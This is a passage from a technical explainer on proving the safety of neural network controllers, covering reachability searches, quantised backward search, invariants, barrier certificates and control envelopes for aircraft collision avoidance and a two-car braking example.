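The graph records which cell the system is in, but not where in the cell. Suppose the cells for the two-car example each cover 10 metres of gap and 5 metres per second of closing speed. The start (20, 10) leads to (13, 4), which lies in the cell with gaps from 10 to 20 and closing speeds from 0 to 5. That cell also contains (10, 5), which leads to (6.5, 2), in the cell with gaps from 0 to 10. This cell also contains (1, 5), from which the cars collide within a second. The graph therefore has a path from the starting region to a collision, although the real trajectory continues from (13, 4) to (9.7, 2.6)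 and (7.43, 1.94). Smaller cells remove many of these false paths but take longer to analyse.

Julian and Kochenderfer first tried the method on a standard control problem, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They used 341,523 cells to prove that the car gets there from every starting position and speed. A cell with a link to itself prevents this proof, because in the graph the car could stay there forever. They kept splitting these cells until the self-links disappeared.

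Fewer than 1% of the cells allowed more than one command. The tool ReluVal, which combines bound propagation with splitting, found all the commands in 73 seconds, while Reluplex took almost 16 hours. Testing 100 random points in each cell took 173 seconds and missed a command in one cell. The search itself took a few seconds.

### The vertical and horizontal systems

In a second paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two systems of their own because some of the real ACAS X systems were not public. One is VerticalCAS, which also appears in the ARCH benchmarks. The other, HorizontalCAS, gives the ownship turn advisories, as ACAS Xu does.

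| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Variables that define a cell | relative altitude, ownship's climb rate, time until horizontal separation is lost | intruder's position (two coordinates) and relative heading |
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions put to ReluVal | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for these questions | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
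| Smallest separation proved | 390 ft vertically | 1,046 ft horizontally |
| Separation required | 100 ft | 500 ft |

HorizontalCAS needs so many questions because each of the 74.1 million cells has to be checked with 40 networks and five advisories. The ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and letting these speeds vary would require far more questions. In both systems, the cells are smallest near the collision states, where loose bounds do the most harm.

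To keep the links few, the bounds on the next state should be tight. For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer bound the next altitude and the next climb rate, and also a combination of the two that does not depend on the pilot's acceleration. The two-car example has the same physics. Whatever the braking,

2 × (next gap) + (next speed) = 2(p − w + a/2) + (w − a) = 2p − w.

For gaps from 20 to 22 and closing speeds from 9 to 10, this quantity lies between 30 and 35. Interval arithmetic allowed a next gap of 12.3 metres together with a next speed of 3, but the quantity would then be only 27.6, so the extra bound excludes that combination.

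The search starts from all cells with the maximum time until the aircraft lose separation. Every second, it also marks the cells at the edge of the sensor range again, because an intruder can appear there at any time.

Both searches check the distance between the aircraft only once a second. This does not weaken the result for HorizontalCAS, because every moment is within half a second of a check, and at these speeds the distance can change by at most 193 feet in that time. Aircraft that are at least 1,046 feet apart at every check therefore never come closer than about 853 feet.

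### Why the search can cover all future time

An intruder may fly alongside the ownship for a long time, so the proof must continue after the countdown reaches zero. From then on the rules no longer change, and the cells marked for the next second depend only on the cells marked now. If two consecutive sets of marked cells are identical, the search has reached a *fixed point*, and all later sets will be identical too. If that set contains no collision, the system is safe for all time. The search reached a fixed point 29 seconds after the countdown ended for VerticalCAS and 115 seconds after it ended for HorizontalCAS.

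The marked set may alternate between several sets instead of reaching a fixed point, and Julian and Kochenderfer recommend checking for such cycles. A finite number of cells has only finitely many subsets, so the sequence must eventually repeat, and if no set in the cycle contains a collision, the proof is equally valid. All their collision avoidance searches reached a fixed point.

Reaching a fixed point does not prove safety if the cells are too crude. In the two-car example, the gap from (20, 10) shrinks towards zero without reaching it. With finitely many boxes, at least one must contain infinitely many states of this trajectory. That box also contains states that combine the tiny gaps of later states with the higher closing speeds of earlier ones, and from some of these the cars collide. So no finite grid of boxes can prove this system safe for all time, however small the boxes are.

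### Delays, inexact turns and sensor errors

The proof does not require the pilot to follow an advisory exactly. For VerticalCAS, it still succeeded when every acceleration could differ from its assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared in either direction, although the proved separation fell to 101 feet. With a tolerance of 6, the search reached a collision, which may be real or a result of the over-approximation.

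HorizontalCAS was much more sensitive, and the proof failed with even a slight tolerance in the turn rates. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks with a lower penalty for issuing alerts. These networks turn the ownship away more often, and the proof succeeded with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second in the turn rates of both the ownship and the intruder.

If the pilot may respond up to three seconds late, the search has to store the recent advisories with each marked cell and allow the pilot to follow any of them. VerticalCAS was no longer provably safe with this delay. If the intruder is slightly above, the system advises a descent, but a pilot still following an older advisory may climb past the intruder. The system then reverses its advice to a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. Forbidding the system to reverse its advice more than once restored the proof.

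To account for sensor errors, the search has to list every advisory that the network could give for any reading consistent with the cell. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore enlarged each HorizontalCAS cell by 5% of its distance from the ownship. ReluVal then took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed because many cells allowed both strong left and strong right regardless of the previous advisory. In the graph, the ownship could alternate between the two advisories until the aircraft collided.

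The method also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because the over-approximation let the intruder move slightly closer each second than it really could, until it caught up.

The same graph can show how late the system may start to react. The proof succeeded for every intruder outside a circle that stretched from 2,000 feet behind the ownship to 11,600 feet ahead of it. It failed for a smaller circle that reached only 10,000 feet ahead.

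### ACAS sXu

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues used the same search on ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They trained 50 networks on a prototype of its lookup table and fixed the speeds at 186 feet per second for the ownship and 142 for the intruder. A grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse to give a conclusive result. With 34.6 million cells, they proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally.

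They also ran the search on the original lookup table. The table below gives the separation proved, in feet, and anything under 500 means the proof failed. The tolerance is both the possible error in the ownship's turn rate and the fastest rate at which the intruder may turn. "Any altitude" includes intruders that begin far above or below, and "same altitude" covers only those that begin at the edge of the horizontal range.

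| Tolerance (degrees per second) | Networks, any altitude | Lookup table, any altitude | Networks, same altitude | Lookup table, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,600.5 | 2,756.1 |
| 0.1 | 818.9 | 410 | 2,545.3 | 1,788.9 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 279.5 | 2,438.2 | 1,777.8 |
| 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 820.1 | 459.6 |

These are lower bounds, so the table's smaller numbers do not show that it brings the aircraft closer together. But the bounds suggest that replacing the table with networks did not make the system less safe.

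Irfan and colleagues also tested an open-loop property, *local robustness*, which requires the network to give the same advisory throughout a small region where the lookup table gives only one. In a random sample of such regions, the typical network was robust in 99.66% of the volume, but one network was robust in only 67%. The closed-loop proof still succeeded, because a wrong advisory that lasts one second does not necessarily lead to a collision.

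### Rounding the state before the network reads it

Most of the 227 hours for HorizontalCAS were spent finding which advisories were possible in each cell. Quantisation reduces this step to one network evaluation per cell, because the controller rounds every state to the centre of its cell before evaluating the network and so gives the same command throughout the cell. This works for networks of any size and design, and graphics processors can evaluate large batches at once. Jia and Rinard had proposed quantisation for open-loop properties. Like any grid method, it suits only controllers with few inputs.

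For the two cars, every state with a gap from 20 to 22 metres and a closing speed from 9 to 10 might round to (21, 9.5). The rear car then brakes at 9.5 − 4.2 = 5.3 from all of these states, whereas under the original rule its braking varies from 4.6 to 6. The next gap is exactly p − w + 2.65, so no over-approximation is necessary. The smallest next gap is 12.65 metres, compared with 13 under the original rule. Rounding changes how the car brakes, so a proof for the rounded system applies to a vehicle only if its controller rounds in the same way.

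Bak and Tran round the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds, rather than the distance and angles that the network takes as inputs. Motion under a fixed advisory is linear in these coordinates, and cells with almost flat sides stay simple to handle from one second to the next.

### Stepping back from a collision

Bak and Tran also search in reverse. They compute the backward reachable set of the collision states and check whether it contains a valid starting state.

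The two-car example shows how this works. In a second with braking, the state (p, w) becomes (0.9p − 0.5w, 0.2p). The cars collide within that second if w ≥ 1.8p. They collide by the end of the following second if the new state meets the same condition,

0.2p ≥ 1.8(0.9p − 0.5w),

which simplifies to w ≥ 1.58p. In general, if the condition for some number of seconds is w ≥ kp, the condition for one more second is

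w ≥ (1.8 − 0.4/k)p.

The factors are 1.8, 1.578, 1.546, 1.541 and so on. They never fall below 1.54, because if one factor k is at least 1.54, the next, 1.8 − 0.4/k, is at least 1.8 − 0.4/1.54, which is slightly more than 1.54. States in which the rear car does not brake cannot lead into this set, because their next closing speed is at most a quarter of the next gap. In the starting region, w is never more than 0.5p, so no starting state leads to a collision, however long the cars drive.

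For ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran first cover all the collision states with pieces. With the intruder's position and heading fixed, they round positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. This takes 4 squares for the collision circle, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading. Each combination occurs with five possible last advisories and with the vertical separation either already lost or running out, which gives

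4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 pieces.

They then search backwards from each piece:

1. Compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the advisory in force during that second. The motion is linear and reversible, so this means multiplying the set by a matrix.
2. List the rounded states that this earlier set overlaps.
3. For each rounded state and each of the five advisories that could have come before, evaluate the matching network once. Keep the rounded state only if the network gives the advisory assumed in step 1.
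4. If a kept rounded state lies entirely more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, stop and report a path from a valid starting state to a collision.
5. Otherwise go back another second from the states that remain. If the network gave the right advisory in all the rounded states, continue with the whole set. If not, cut the set along the cell boundaries and continue with each kept part.

A branch of the search ends when no rounded state passes the test in step 3. If every branch from every piece ends this way, the rounded system is safe.

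Because there are only five possible advisories, the search can assume each one in turn and run the network forwards to check whether it outputs that advisory, so the procedure doesn't require inverting the network.

### The two theorems

The first theorem is soundness. If the search ends with "safe" for every piece, the rounded system has no path from a valid starting state to a collision. To prove this, Bak and Tran suppose such a path exists. Its last state lies in one of the pieces, because the pieces cover all collisions. The state before it lies in the exact earlier set and passes the network test, so the search keeps it. The same is true for every earlier state, so the search reaches the starting state and reports it instead of ending with "safe".

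The theorem holds only under the idealised assumptions of Bak and Tran's model. The search could also run forever if some path led backwards indefinitely without reaching a valid starting state. They mention this possibility in a footnote and say it never happened in practice.

The second theorem is their version of completeness. When the search finds a path in the rounded system, they run the original, unrounded system from a point inside the set of starting states the search found. If that run does not collide, they halve the three step sizes in turn to make the rounding finer, and search again. The theorem states that this eventually produces either a proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

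The proof has two cases. In the first, the original system is "robustly unsafe", meaning that some small ball of starting states all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in a collision. Because the motion is reversible, the ball reaches the collision circle as a set with nonzero volume. Once the pieces are small enough, one of them fits inside this set, and the paper argues that searching backwards from that piece finds a real collision.

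If the system is unsafe but not robustly so, the argument relies on the finite precision of 32-bit numbers, because the rounding would eventually become as fine as the computer's arithmetic. Bak and Tran accept that refining the whole state space this far would be impractical, and suggest refining only the regions where the last search found collisions.

### Collisions in the original networks

At the coarsest rounding, the search found paths to collisions within about a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these on the original networks and found that the paths still ended in collisions, so no refinement was necessary.

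In one case, the intruder approaches at 1,113 feet per second while the ownship flies at only 140. The network commands a turn at the first reading after the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest either extending the system's range, which would mean retraining the networks, or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

The second case is worse, because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship flies at 114. The starting values imply that if the ownship flew straight, the intruder would cross behind it and pass about 4,300 feet to its right. Instead, the system starts advising right turns when the intruder is more than 54,000 feet away. Over the next 54 seconds, the ownship turns right through 88 degrees, into the intruder's path, and the distance between them falls to 254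 feet.

Because many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also halved the rounding steps for position and speed. The search covered 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and found no path to a collision. The slowest piece took 63 seconds.

The proof covers every intruder speed and direction of approach, but only for the rounded system and only at the once-a-second checks, which can miss a direct hit.

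The proof does not extend far below 1,000 feet per second. For ownship speeds from 950 to 1,000, the rounded system was safe at equal altitude but not when vertical separation was running out. After refining the rounding, Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. In that collision, the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when vertical separation runs out, 1.5 feet less than the 500-foot limit.

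Bak and Tran also repeated the HorizontalCAS analysis at the same fixed speeds, using the larger ACAS Xu networks. Their search needed 38,400 pieces instead of 74 million cells and took 60.6 seconds. Even if all 128 virtual processors were busy throughout, that is about two hours of processor time, roughly a hundredth of the 227 hours. Julian and Kochenderfer's result is stronger, because their proof applies to the networks without rounding. Their method can also account for delays and inexact turns, while Bak and Tran assume that the ownship follows every advisory exactly.

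### Searching backwards without rounding

If the network can output any number in a range, it is impossible to try every possible command, and running the network in reverse does not work either. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, give two reasons why the reverse calculation fails. A ReLU node outputs zero for every negative input, so an output of zero does not determine the input. In the two-car example, zero braking could have come from any state with w ≤ 0.2p. The weight matrices between layers also may not be invertible.

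A backward search can use only forward bounds on the network. For each step back, the method first computes a box around all states from which some permitted command leads to the target, regardless of what the network would output. Over this box, it bounds the network's output between two linear functions. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which some command between these bounds leads to the target. This gives a smaller box containing every state from which the real controller leads there. If the physics is non-linear, the method replaces it with piecewise linear bounds and uses mixed-integer programming, which is slower but can represent a ReLU network exactly.

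The calculation also needs limits on the states that can occur, because the set of collisions puts no realistic limit on a vehicle's speed. For the two cars, suppose the closing speed never exceeds 10 metres per second. The table gives the largest gap, in metres, from which a collision still seems possible.

| Seconds before the collision | New box each second | All seconds in one calculation |
|---|---|---|
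| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 26.2 | 6.5 |

With a new box each second, the bound passes 20 metres at the fourth step and reaches the starting region, so the proof fails. As in the forward direction, keeping every second's constraints in one calculation avoids the states that each new box wrongly includes, but the calculation grows with every step.

Backward analysis is still less developed than forward analysis, despite continued progress. *BernBRS* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult", and according to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) tighten the boxes iteratively. They start from the full range of possible states, compute a box of states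 that may lead to a collision, and then repeat the calculation with that box as the new range. The bounds on the physics are tighter over the smaller range, so the next box is usually smaller again. They stop when the box's volume hardly changes.

Disturbances can determine whether a given state leads to a collision. A safety proof therefore needs a backward set that includes every state that *may* lead to one. A proof that the system reaches a goal needs the set of states that *must* reach it, and over-approximating that set would be unsound.

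### When searching backwards is cheaper

The direction of the search matters most when the starting region and the unsafe set differ greatly in size. In ACAS Xu, an encounter can start from any direction at a wide range of headings and speeds, while the collision circle is only 1,000 feet across. Most encounters never come near a collision, and a backward search skips them. If the claim covers only a narrow set of starting states, as in most of the ARCH benchmarks, a forward search has the same advantage. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that forward sets are mainly useful for checking one particular starting set, whereas a backward set shows in general which states are safe.

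Searching backwards also helps when trajectories pass an obstacle on both sides, because a single convex forward set containing them all also covers the obstacle, as a merged box does. Rober and colleagues show such a case, where the forward proof fails but the backward sets from the obstacle never touch the starting region.

Depending on the physics, either direction can work better. A controller that steadies a vehicle brings nearby states together, so sets of states shrink going forwards and grow going backwards. In the two-car example, each second of braking reduces the area of a set to a tenth, so going back one second multiplies it by ten. The motion of two aircraft under a fixed advisory preserves the volume of a set of positions and velocities, so Bak and Tran's sets do not grow in this way.

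For networks without rounding, a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one, because it includes solving the forward problem over a larger set of states. Akinwande and colleagues therefore combine the two directions. To verify a claim over 20 steps, they might compute 15 steps forwards from the starting region and 5 steps backwards from the unsafe set. The system is safe over those 20 steps if none of the forward sets touches the unsafe set and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets. In their tests, they computed at least three quarters of the steps forwards, including 47 out of 50 for one model car. They report better results than with forward analysis alone, but leave finding the best division between the two directions to future work.

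## Proving safety for all time by checking one control step

Forward and backward searches both follow trajectories from one second to the next, so their errors build up and long encounters take more work than short ones. A proof by induction does not follow trajectories at all. It requires a set S of states that meets three conditions:

1. S contains the whole starting region.
2. S contains no collision states.
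3. If the closed loop is in S at the start of a control step, it is in S again at the end, and no collision happens in between.

The first condition means that the loop starts in S. The third means that a step from any state in S leads to another state in S, so the loop never leaves. The second means that none of these states is a collision. S is therefore an invariant that proves safety for all time. Only the third condition depends on the controller and the physics, and it concerns a single step.

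### The proof for the two cars

S must exclude states that lead to a collision, as well as states without a positive gap. The set of all states with a positive gap fails the third condition because it includes states such as (5, 9), from which the cars collide within a second.

A set that works is

p > 0 and 0 ≤ w ≤ p.

The set contains the starting region, where w is at most 10 and p is at least 20, and it contains no collisions because p is positive. The third condition has two cases.

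If the rear car brakes, the next gap is 0.9p − 0.5w. Since w is at most p, this is at least 0.4p. The next closing speed is 0.2p, which is at most half the next gap.

If the rear car does not brake, w is at most 0.2p, so the next gap, p − w, is at least 0.8p. The closing speed stays at w, so it is at most a quarter of the next gap.

In both cases the next gap is positive and the next closing speed lies between zero and that gap, so the cars are still in S. The gap never grows during a second, so if it is positive at the end, it was positive throughout. The cars therefore never collide, however long they drive.

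The search over cells showed that no finite grid of boxes could prove this. S works because it has a sloping edge, w = p, along which the permitted closing speed shrinks to zero with the gap.

There is some freedom in choosing the slope. If the edge is w = kp, the worst state after braking has a gap of (0.9 − 0.5k)p and a closing speed of 0.2p, so the third condition requires

0.2 ≤ k(0.9 − 0.5k).

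This is true for k from about 0.26 to 1.54. The starting region requires k to be at least 0.5, and the backward calculation reached a limit of 1.54. With k = 1.7, the set would include (10, 17), which leads to (0.5, 2) and then to a collision.

### Barrier certificates

A set with a complicated shape is easier to handle if a single function describes it. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that is positive throughout the starting region, is zero or negative at every collision, and never falls from positive to zero or below. The states with B > 0 then form an invariant.

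For the two cars, B = p − w is a certificate. It is at least 10 in the starting region. At a collision p is zero or negative, and w is never negative, so B is at most zero. After a second with braking, its value is

(0.9p − 0.5w) − 0.2p = 0.7p − 0.5w,

and after a second without braking it is p − 2w. Both are positive whenever w is less than p and the corresponding case applies.

If the controller acts continuously, the third condition concerns the rate at which B changes. Requiring that B never decrease would be too strict, since a car has to be able to approach another car. The usual condition, in its simplest form, is

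dB/dt ≥ −B.

B may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If B starts at 5, it is at least 5e^(−t) at time t, so it never reaches zero.

Much of the literature concerns *control barrier functions*, which require only that some available command satisfies this condition in each state. A valid control barrier function proves that a safe controller exists, but a particular neural network may output a different command. Proving that the network is safe requires showing that the condition holds for the command it outputs.

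Finding a certificate by hand is difficult for most systems. If the physics and the certificate are both polynomials, *sum-of-squares programming* can search for one automatically by writing the expressions that must not be negative as sums of squares, but someone must still choose suitable polynomial terms. For other systems, researchers often train a second neural network as B. The training draws random states, pushes B up at safe ones and down at unsafe ones, and penalises it wherever it falls too fast. Because the training uses finitely many states, it does not prove that B meets these conditions everywhere.

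### The coverage problem returns

Checking a certificate again means proving something about infinitely many states, and the main method is still to divide them into pieces. For the two cars, with gaps up to 40 metres, the states with 0 ≤ w ≤ p form a triangle. The line w = 0.2p, where braking begins, cuts it in two.

| Part | Corners (p, w) | Next value of B at the corners |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | (0, 0), (40, 8), (40, 40) | 0, 24, 8 |
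| Not braking | (0, 0), (40, 0), (40, 8) | 0, 40, 24 |

The next value of B is linear on each triangle, so it lies between its values at the corners. It is zero only at (0, 0), which is not in S, and positive everywhere else, so two triangles are enough to prove safety for all time. Unlike boxes, triangles can follow the sloping edge down to (0, 0).

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) also divides the state space into triangles when there are two variables, and into their higher-dimensional counterparts, *simplices*, when there are more. Its certificates are neural networks, so B is not linear on a simplex, and the paper bounds it between linear functions as CROWN does. It also bounds the slope of B, because the rate of change of B is its slope multiplied by the rate at which the state changes.

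That product is a new difficulty, since both factors vary over the simplex. Vertovec and colleagues bound it with a standard trick, the McCormick relaxation. If x is at least 1 and y is at least 3, then (x − 1)(y − 3) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ 3x + y − 3,

a linear bound on the product. With every term linear, the corners of the simplex again settle the question. If the bounds prove neither the conditions nor a violation, the algorithm refines the simplex by halving it along its longest edge.

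The table gives their results for six problems. They compared the method with dReal, a general solver for non-linear formulas, on the four problems without a free control input. All the times were measured on a desktop computer with an old graphics card.

| Hidden layers of the certificate | Time (s) | Simplices examined | Time with dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 | 1,432 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 | 3,554 | 1,820 |
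| 64, 64 | 25.4 | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

The method proved all six certificates valid and was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two problems that dReal could solve. Most of the systems are small, and several have two state variables. The last row appears to be the cart-pole, which has four. Its proof needed three million simplices, even though the claim was only that some force of up to 10 newtons can always keep the cart within 2 metres of the centre.

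Unlike the method of dividing the starting region, this check looks only one control step ahead, so doubling the horizon takes no extra computation and errors don't build up over time. However, it has to cover the whole invariant, not just the starting region. The spacecraft and quadrotor benchmarks start in a small part of the state space, but a certificate for them would have to hold everywhere the vehicle might go. The number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and most pieces lie where B or the third condition is close to zero.

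In these tests the neural network is the certificate, not the controller. Vertovec and colleagues note that their bounds also work when a network is part of the physics, so the method could in principle include a fixed network controller. In a 2024 review of related work, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer wrote that the only verified certificates for network controllers in continuous time had been for single-layer linear controllers.

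A failed check shows that this certificate is wrong, but the vehicle may still be safe, and a different certificate may prove it. Developers usually add the failing state to the training data, retrain the certificate and check it again.

### Checking a network against a set of permitted commands

An invariant usually leaves the controller some choice. For the two cars, braking of strength a keeps the state in S if the next closing speed, w − a, lies between zero and the next gap, p − w + a/2. Rearranging gives

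(4w − 2p)/3 ≤ a ≤ w.

This range is a *control envelope*, a rule that gives the permitted commands in each state. At (20, 10) it permits any braking from 0 to 10, but at (10, 10) it requires at least 6.7. Any controller that obeys the envelope, learned or not, keeps the cars in S and therefore never causes a collision.

A network is safe if its command is permitted in every state in S. The original rule, a = ReLU(w − 0.2p), meets this condition. Its command never exceeds w. When the car brakes, w − 0.2p is above the lower limit as long as w is at most 1.4p, and w is at most p everywhere in S. When the car does not brake, w is at most 0.2p, so the lower limit is negative and zero braking is enough. The controller with a tenth of the strength fails because it brakes at only 0.8 at (10, 10).

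This test is an open-loop property, but it guarantees closed-loop safety because the proof of the envelope has already dealt with the motion.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a general method, which they named VerSAILLE. It starts from an envelope that someone has already proved safe in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems that combine decisions with differential equations. A tool converts the envelope into a formula about the state and the command. A network verifier then has to establish, for every input,

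state in the invariant → the network's command is permitted.

Their first theorem states that if a sound verifier finds no case where the network acts outside the envelope, the closed loop is safe for all time. The proof expresses the network as a program in the same logic as the envelope and shows that the envelope permits everything the program does. The envelope's own proof doesn't depend on the network, so after retraining a controller, only the verifier's check has to be repeated.

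### Splitting non-linear questions into linear ones

Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a realistic envelope contains squares and products. Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, in a fixed format. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which translates the question for them in four steps:

1. Enclose each non-linear expression between piecewise linear bounds. For speeds from 0 to 10, for example, v² is at most 10v, with an error of up to 25. Using separate lines for 0 to 5 and 5 to 10 reduces the error to 6.25.
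2. Divide the network's input space into pieces on which the same linear constraints apply, and collect all the forbidden outputs for each piece in a single query.
3. Pass each query to an ordinary verifier. They used nnenum.
4. If the verifier reports a violation, check it against the original non-linear constraints.

The grouping in the second step matters because computing a network's possible outputs is slow. Suppose the input space has three pieces, and the forbidden combinations of inputs and outputs form seven regions. A simple translation produces seven queries and analyses some pieces three times, while Mosaic produces only three queries. For the vertical collision avoidance problem described below, a simple translation could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

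The fourth step makes the method complete for questions about one evaluation of the network. The first step's linear bounds are slightly too loose, so some reported violations are not real. Each reported violation lies in a region of inputs where every ReLU node stays either on or off, so the network is a linear formula there. A solver for non-linear arithmetic can then decide whether the region contains a real violation, working with only a few input variables instead of hundreds of nodes.

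### Vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight of the VerticalCAS networks, each of which has 270 ReLU nodes and handles one previous advisory. They took the envelope and the invariant from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. The intruder flies level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship. The ownship climbs or descends at up to 100 feet per second, and between 6 and 40 seconds remain until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

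| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Regions with a forbidden advisory | Time to the first (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none | – |
| Descend, at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb, at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
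| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

For the six unsafe networks, the method lists every region in which the network gives a forbidden advisory, not just one example. Developers can use the list to retrain the network or to decide where another controller should take over. In one case, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate. Six seconds after the second instruction, the aircraft are too close, although a collision was avoidable.

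One of the two proofs required the exact check in the fourth step, because the linear bounds alone produced false violations for the "do not climb" network.

The two proofs have considerable gaps. They ignore "clear of conflict", so a network that fails to issue an advisory when it should could still pass. They cover only level intruders, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found collisions for these two networks as well. Even for level intruders, they do not prove the whole system safe, because another network takes over as soon as the advisory changes, and the other six networks are unsafe.

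These results seem to contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's search, which proved that VerticalCAS keeps aircraft at least 390 feet apart. The findings probably differ partly because the two studies checked different states and modeled the pilot's response differently. Julian and Kochenderfer's search covered only states reachable from the start of an encounter under its over-approximation. Teuber and colleagues checked every state in the invariant with every previous advisory, including combinations that may never occur.

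Any proof by induction fails if the network gives a wrong command in a state that the invariant includes, even if the vehicle never reaches that state and is therefore safe. The remedy is to find a smaller invariant that leaves the state out.

Other case studies took less time. The method finished in 47 to 300 seconds for a cruise control network, depending on the size of the network and the linear bounds. It also showed that a controller for steering an airship was unsafe in large parts of its input space. The controller had performed very well in simulations with random wind because the dangerous gusts were too unlikely to appear in them.

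The VerticalCAS networks were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. A single ACAS Xu network is only slightly larger, so its size alone would probably not prevent verification.

### Envelopes with no room for error

A proof about one step assumes that the vehicle carries out each command exactly. Suppose the rear car's brakes always deliver 0.1 metres per second squared less than the controller commands. From (20, 10), the cars then collide in the fourteenth second. The controller normally brings the gap and the closing speed down towards zero together, but with this error the closing speed never falls below 0.1 metres per second, so the gap eventually closes.

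The trouble arises because the envelope narrows as the gap shrinks. At w = p, it permits braking from 2p/3 to p, a range p/3 wide. An error of 0.1 hardly matters when the gap is 30 metres, but at 10 centimetres it is larger than the whole range, which is only about 0.03 wide.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give a simpler example. A robot drives towards a wall and chooses its speed v for the next T seconds. If it can only move forwards, the rule Tv ≤ p, where p is its distance from the wall, is safe with exact arithmetic. If its actual speed can be slightly higher than the chosen one, the rule fails near the wall. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors can still add up until the robot hits the wall. If the robot can also reverse, it can stay safe by choosing v so that T(v + δ) ≤ p, where δ is the largest possible error.

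They treat this as a game in which the controller chooses a command and an opponent then changes it by up to δ. An envelope is robust if it leaves the controller a winning choice in every state of the invariant. The cruise control envelope from the 2024 study was not robust, because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. After correcting it, they proved the same kind of network safe for all time with errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. The proof took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without errors. They also proved the two safe VerticalCAS networks safe with small errors, in 27 and 19 minutes.

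The errors can come from brakes, engines, or rounding inside the computer. The same study generated versions of the networks that use low-precision arithmetic and keep rounding errors within the proved limit.

### Checking only the critical states

In many states the next command makes no difference to safety. In the two-car example, if w is at most p/2, the envelope permits any braking from zero to w. The rear car has to brake by a minimum amount only when w is between p/2 and p, so a proof could check the controller only in those states.

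In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues applied this to a simplified game between two aircraft in a vertical plane. The aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speeds, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every time step. The intruder tries to cause a collision, but the ownship's maximum acceleration is a third higher (0.2 against 0.15 in the simulation's units). The ownship's controller is a network with two hidden layers of 16 nodes, which learned by trial and error to avoid the intruder with as little change in altitude as possible.

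They sort the states into four groups:

- *safeable*: whatever the ownship does now, it can still avoid the intruder at the next step
- *critical*: it can still avoid the intruder at the next step, but only if it chooses the right acceleration now
- *unsafe*: whatever it does now, it can no longer be sure of avoiding the intruder
- *fail*: a collision is unavoidable or already happening

An encounter that begins in a safeable state must pass through a critical state before it can become unsafe. If the network selects an appropriate acceleration in every critical state, the safeable and critical states together form an invariant. The idea grew out of work on back-up controllers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In that work, the back-up takes over whenever the vehicle reaches a critical state (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, *Verification of Safety in Artificial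 Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, 2021).

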